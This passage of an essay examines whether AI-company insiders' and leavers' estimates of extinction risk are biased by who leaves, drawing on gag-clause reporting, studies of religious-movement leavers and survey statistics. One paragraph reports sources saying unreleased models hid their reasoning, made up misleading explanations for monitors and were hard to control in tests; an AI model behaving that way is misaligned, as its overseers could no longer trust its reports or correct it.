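All this matters less if insiders' opinions about extinction aren't worth much. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that people at AI companies have special knowledge of the risk. In a 2024 essay they argued that a believable probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory of what causes them. Neither exists for human extinction by AI, so in their view an insider who says 10% is guessing. Financial Express reported that other critics have called such warnings unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them.

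Scott Rosenberg, an editor at Axios, observed that believing AI will either save or destroy the world is self-serving for the people who build it, because it puts their work at the centre of the universe. Landymore similarly notes that resignations sometimes also advertise the leaver's next company.

Coxon insisted that the fear was not a marketing stunt, but the better reply to the critics is that insiders have relevant information that outsiders lack. Axios's sources described unreleased models that had hidden how they reached their answers or made up misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. They said these systems had become difficult, and at times impossible, to control during tests. Robinson had overseen the safety reports for a dozen launches, so he was in a good position to judge whether OpenAI was careful. Zarkesh wrote that measurements of how fast models improve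 during pretraining are among the companies' most closely guarded secrets, though OpenAI had recently published some of its own.

The reply works for some claims but not others. An insider can know that a model deceived its testers, or that a team cut a check short to meet a deadline, and an outsider would be foolish to ignore her. But estimating a 10% or 50% chance of extinction also takes assumptions about how future systems will behave and how governments will react, and working at Anthropic doesn't help anyone much to judge those. Hubinger and Irving both know a great deal about AI systems, yet their figures, taken at face value, are far apart.

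Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies to insiders who think the risk is low. If nobody at an AI company can estimate the chance of extinction, a survey in which staff put it at 0.1% is no more informative than one in which they put it at 30%. Correcting for survivorship bias would be more useful for a question such as whether the company follows its own safety rules, because staff know the answer from experience and the people who saw the worst violations may have left.

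Leavers' knowledge also goes out of date, and in AI this can happen within months. Coxon resigned in early September 2026, so he may never have seen the models that Axios's sources described in November. Kokotajlo left two years before that. Both can still say how their employers behaved while they were there, but only the people who stayed can say what the newest systems do in testing.

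## Finding out what the people who left believe

The easiest former insiders to find are those who gave interviews or published their resignation letters, but their views are a poor guide to what the rest believe. Journalists are more likely to cover someone who left out of alarm than someone who left for a shorter commute, and public critics may have grown more alarmed since they left. However, some leavers have signed contracts that forbid them to criticise their former employer, so the public record can understate alarm among leavers as well as overstate it.

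### Contracts that forbid criticism

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. According to an extract on Willison's blog, people who refused to sign could lose all the company equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

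Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a reply in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He conceded that its exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said he hadn't known about it. Within days Vox obtained leaked documents with such terms, and Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed them.

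OpenAI then told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the ban on criticism. It also promised to drop the ban from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing agreements, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from soon afterwards, noted how few people had publicly confirmed their release and drew a comparison with warrant canaries. These are statements some companies publish saying they have never had to hand over client data under a secret warrant. A company takes its statement down if such a warrant arrives, so readers can infer what it is not allowed to tell them. A survey of former staff could similarly ask each person to confirm that no agreement limits what they can say. Someone under a secret agreement could leave that question blank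 without breaking any promise.

A similar clause came to light at Google DeepMind in Britain in October 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries, told the BBC that in principle she could never criticise the company. Colleagues checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reported that a Google executive had promised not to enforce it against leavers. The company also removed the lifetime restriction for new hires, but IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* pointed out that existing contracts had not changed.

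British law already cancels such a clause to the extent that it stops a worker from disclosing certain failures in the public interest, such as crimes or dangers to health and safety. That might protect a former employee who describes a botched safety test, but it might not protect one who says only that she thinks catastrophe is 20% likely, since she isn't reporting any particular failure. One DeepMind employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause but feared that it would silence colleagues anyway.

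### Public critics and ordinary leavers in religious movements

Sociologists of religion faced the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when former members of groups such as the Unification Church (the "Moonies") were telling newspapers about brainwashing and exploitation. Chryssides (2019) notes in *The Insider/Outsider Debate* that hostile former members tend to get most of the attention from the media and campaigners. Researchers wanted to know whether these hostile former members were typical of the people who had left.

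The sociologist David Bromley sorted leavers by how they leave. What he calls an apostate testifies against her former group as part of an organised opposition. A defector negotiates her exit with the group's leaders and accepts most of the blame for leaving. Introvigne (1999), in *Defectors, Ordinary Leavetakers and Apostates*, pays more attention to the ordinary leavetaker, who loses interest and moves on. Journalists rarely hear from these people.

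Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left the Unification Church, the Hare Krishna movement or the Children of God, and asked how they now felt about their time as members. Sixty-seven percent said they were wiser for the experience, 9% felt duped or brainwashed, and 7% were angry. Wright found his interviewees through posters, newspaper advertisements and word of mouth, so he could not tell how well they represented everyone who had left.

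Trudy Solomon surveyed former members of the Unification Church and found that those with more exposure to the anti-cult movement, a network of campaigns against such groups, tended to be more hostile. James Lewis's *Reconstructing the "Cult" Experience* (1986) reports the same pattern among 154 former members of controversial movements. Some leavers had been through deprogramming, in which people working for the family argued a member out of her beliefs, often after seizing her by force. *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts*, a study of 66 people, found that most still felt notable loyalty to the church and its beliefs an average of 3.8 years after leaving, but those who had been deprogrammed were more negative.

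Campaigners may have made these people hostile, or they may have been hostile already and sought the campaigners out. We can't tell from the surveys which happened, because nobody recorded the leavers' opinions when they left. The same doubt applies to a former AI researcher who joins a campaign group and then gives a higher risk estimate than her old colleagues do.

Introvigne worked from a complete list of leavers. He studied the French branch of New Acropolis, a group that calls itself a school of philosophy but that a parliamentary report had listed as a cult. French law required it to keep records of members' fees, so his team could identify all 530 people who had stopped paying between January 1986 and April 1997. The team mailed each of them a questionnaire. The post office returned 236, mostly because people had moved, and 120 of the other 294 people replied.

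When asked for their main reason for leaving, 65% of respondents chose the answer that the experience had been interesting but had lasted long enough. Introvigne classed 11.7% as apostates and 16.7% as defectors, which leaves more than 70% as ordinary leavetakers. He also reported that, of those who said the largest French anti-cult organisation had played a role in their departure, 88.9% had become apostates. The other percentages imply that this group had only nine people, eight of whom were apostates.

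Apostates might have been less willing to answer because French anti-cult campaigners regarded Introvigne's institute as an apologist for cults, but they might also have been more willing because they like to argue with scholars. Introvigne thought these effects might cancel out, but he couldn't check.

Suppose the people who left a laboratory divided in roughly the same way, with 12% putting the chance of catastrophe at 50% and the other 88% putting it at 8%. The leavers would average 13%. If a fifth of the cohort had left and the stayers averaged 5%, the cohort mean would be 6.6%. An analyst who assumed that every leaver agreed with the public critics, at 50%, would estimate the cohort mean at 14%. The worried share of leavers could be much larger at a laboratory than in a religious movement, but an analyst can't find that share by reading interviews.

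An unrepresentative witness can still be telling the truth. In a 1995 English custody case about the Children of God, Lord Justice Ward thought one former member was making the group look as bad as she could, but he found that it still looked very bad after allowing for her exaggeration. An engineer's account of seeing her company falsify a safety test is good evidence about the test, whatever others who left think.

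### Following people after they leave

The strongest method is to survey people when they join and every year afterwards, including after they leave. Each time, they estimate the risk of a precisely worded event, such as an accident that kills at least a million people before 2050. A university or some other outside body collects the estimates, and it needs a personal email address for each person, not a work one.

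Averaging all the answers then gives the cohort mean, so nobody has to guess what the leavers think. Researchers can also use the records to test directly for selective exit, by comparing what people said one year with who had left by the next. If 100 of 1,000 recruits put the risk at 20% or more, and 30 of those 100 leave within a year compared with 90 of the other 900, the worried recruits are three times as likely to leave. They would also need to compare people with similar jobs, pay and length of service.

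The same records would show how much people's views harden after they leave. If leavers' average estimate rose from 20% to 30% in the year after their departure while stayers' rose from 5% to 9%, four points of the leavers' rise could reflect news everyone heard. The other six would need a different explanation, such as the influence of the people they now spend time with.

Yearly surveys can miss a rapid change of mind. Someone who puts the risk at 5% in January, sees a frightening test result in March and resigns in June would count as a calm leaver, so the researchers should ask again whenever somebody gives notice. Some leavers will also stop answering, perhaps starting with the most alarmed or the most indifferent. In a small team this method may never work, because if only three of 30 people are worried, one resignation can't show whether worried people are more likely to leave.

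The AI Impacts surveys don't follow people in this way, because each one uses a new list of authors. Baobao Zhang and colleagues came closer in 2019, when they surveyed people who had answered the 2016 survey as well as researchers who hadn't. But they mainly wanted to know when AI would reach various abilities, not whether worried researchers had left the field.

### Surveying former staff from a complete list

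An organisation that has kept no such records can still ask its former staff what they think now. An outside body would use the payroll to list everyone who had left in, say, the past five years, then send them and current staff the same question in the same month. A complete list matters more than a large number of replies, because a thousand volunteers from a campaign group's mailing list would mostly be people who sympathise with the campaign.

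Introvigne's survey is a useful model, although it was about a philosophy school. His team checked the membership records for signs of tampering, kept no copies of the address labels and encouraged people to reply anonymously. Its main weakness was that 45% of the questionnaires never arrived. An employer may have better addresses, especially for people who still hold its shares or are due a pension.

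Researchers could then pursue a random sample of the people who hadn't replied. Suppose 160 of 400 former staff reply, and their answers average 12%. The researchers pick 50 of the other 240 at random, telephone them repeatedly, and get answers from 40, which average 7%. If those 40 people are typical of the 240, the average for all 400 leavers is 9%, rather than the 12% the researchers would have reported without the calls.

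If the employer refuses to hand over its list, the outside body could build a rougher one from LinkedIn profiles, which show people's previous jobs. It would miss people who had deleted their profiles or never had one.

Former staff can probably report their present opinions more accurately than the opinions they held when they left. Someone who has since become a campaigner may remember being alarmed earlier than she was, while someone who has taken a similar job elsewhere may remember being calmer than she was. The survey can cover both, but answers about the past should count as weaker evidence. Palisade Research has published interviews with former AI company staff, but people who agree to appear on camera are not a substitute for a sample drawn from a full list of former staff.

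### What people tell their employer on the way out

Many employers interview people who are about to leave. An exit interview reaches someone before her views change or her address goes out of date, but she is talking to an organisation whose reference she may need. An engineer who tells the personnel department that she wants a new challenge may, like Bromley's defectors, be giving an account that suits both sides.

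In a 1985 study, Zarandona and Camuso compared the reasons people gave for leaving in exit interviews with those they gave 18 months later. Many more people blamed their supervisors the second time, and fewer blamed their pay. The later answers aren't necessarily truer, since people can come to resent an old boss, but the change is large enough to make exit interviews doubtful evidence of why people leave. The explanation Joseph Rotblat agreed to give for leaving Los Alamos would also have misled an interviewer.

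The Nuclear Regulatory Commission surveyed departing staff about topics including fear of reprisal, which shows that an employer can at least raise an awkward subject. But people's reasons for leaving don't show how large they think the risk is. An engineer who leaves for a higher salary may also think a meltdown is likely. An exit interview meant to measure survivorship bias would therefore ask everyone who leaves to estimate the risk as a probability, and let them send the answer directly to an outside body.

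### Giving more weight to stayers who resemble leavers

When nobody can reach the leavers, an analyst can use similar stayers to stand in for them, usually by inverse probability weighting. The analyst sorts everyone who joined into groups, using facts the employer recorded before anybody left, such as team and seniority. She works out what fraction of each group is still there and weights each stayer's answer by one divided by that fraction, so a stayer from a group that has lost half its members counts twice.

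Suppose a cohort starts with 60 product staff and 40 safety staff. The 54 product staff who stay put the risk at 4% on average, and the 20 safety staff who stay put it at 20%. The unweighted average across the 74 stayers is 8.3%. If the stayers in each group are weighted to represent everyone who started in it, the average rises to 10.4%.

This is correct only if the people who left each team thought much like those who stayed. If the safety staff who left averaged 35%, the true cohort mean is 13.4%, and the weights close only two fifths of the gap. The analyst knew which team had lost people but not which of its members were most alarmed. Risk estimates recorded when people joined would be far more useful for sorting them.

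Weighting fails when nobody as worried as the leavers remains. If everyone who joined with an estimate above 50% has gone, no stayer's answer can be weighted to represent theirs. The analyst can merge them with the next most worried group, but then she is assuming what she wanted to find out. Weighting is also unreliable when only a few such people remain. If one of ten remains in a cohort of 100, her answer counts ten times, and the cohort's average will differ by three percentage points depending on whether she answers 30% or 60%.

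Weighting increases the error caused by stayers who hide their views. If the 20 remaining safety staff in the example say 10% instead of 20% out of fear, the plain average falls by 2.7 points and the weighted average by 4.

Pollsters routinely use weights, with mixed success. In spring 2021, two very large American surveys weighted their answers by characteristics such as age and sex. They still overestimated the share of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by 14 and 17 percentage points, according to *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*. AI Impacts could not weight its surveys even crudely to account for researchers who have left, because it has no list of them.

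### How far off the stayers' average could be

Even without data on the leavers' opinions, an analyst can bound a cohort's mean risk estimate, because each leaver's estimate must lie between 0% and 100%. If 20% of the cohort has left and the stayers' estimates average 5%, the stayers contribute 0.8 × 5%, or 4 percentage points, to the cohort mean. The leavers contribute between 0 and 20 percentage points, so the cohort mean is between 4% and 24%.

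The economist Charles Manski developed this approach from around 1990. He argued that researchers should first report what the data imply with the fewest possible assumptions, and then add assumptions one at a time so that readers can see how much of the answer depends on each. If q is the share of the cohort that is missing, the limits are

lowest cohort mean = (1 − q) × stayers' mean + q × lowest possible leavers' mean

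highest cohort mean = (1 − q) × stayers' mean + q × highest possible leavers' mean

The table applies them to stayers who average 5%.

| Share of cohort missing | Assumption about the missing people | Cohort mean |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 4% to 24% |
| 20% | They average at least as much as the stayers | 5% to 24% |
| 20% | They average between 5% and 50% | 5% to 14% |
| 5% | None | 4.75% to 9.75% |
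| 5% | They average 50% | 7.25% |
| 46% | None | 2.7% to 48.7% |

The last row describes a laboratory that has hired 1,000 people and gets answers from 540 of them. "Missing" in that row includes current staff who ignored the survey as well as people who have left.

Without assumptions about what the missing people believe, the range is exactly as wide as their share of the group, so narrowing it takes answers from leavers rather than a more careful survey of the stayers. If half of the missing 20% replied to a survey and gave an average estimate of 13%, the range would shrink from 4–24% to 5.3–15.3%, with no assumption about the other half.

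The limits on a median are often closer together. If 20% of a cohort has left, the cohort's median must lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the stayers' answers. If those two answers are 3% and 8%, the cohort's median is between them, even if every leaver thinks catastrophe is certain. Once half the cohort is missing, the limits are too wide to be useful.

Introvigne's figures show how little a survey with a low response rate can establish by itself. Of the 530 leavers, 410 did not answer, and 14 of the 120 who did (11.7%) were apostates. The share of apostates among all the leavers could therefore be anything from 2.6%, if none of the 410 were apostates, to 80%, if all of them were. The true share is very unlikely to be near 80%, but that judgment assumes that the people who didn't answer were at least somewhat like those who did.

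To use any of these limits, an analyst has to know how many people have left. That number is hard to get for a whole field such as AI research, which has no single payroll. An employer knows its own number and could publish it with the results of a staff survey without revealing any individual's views. If only 5% of the people who ever joined a company had left, and every current employee answered the survey, readers would know that the stayers' average was at most five points too low.
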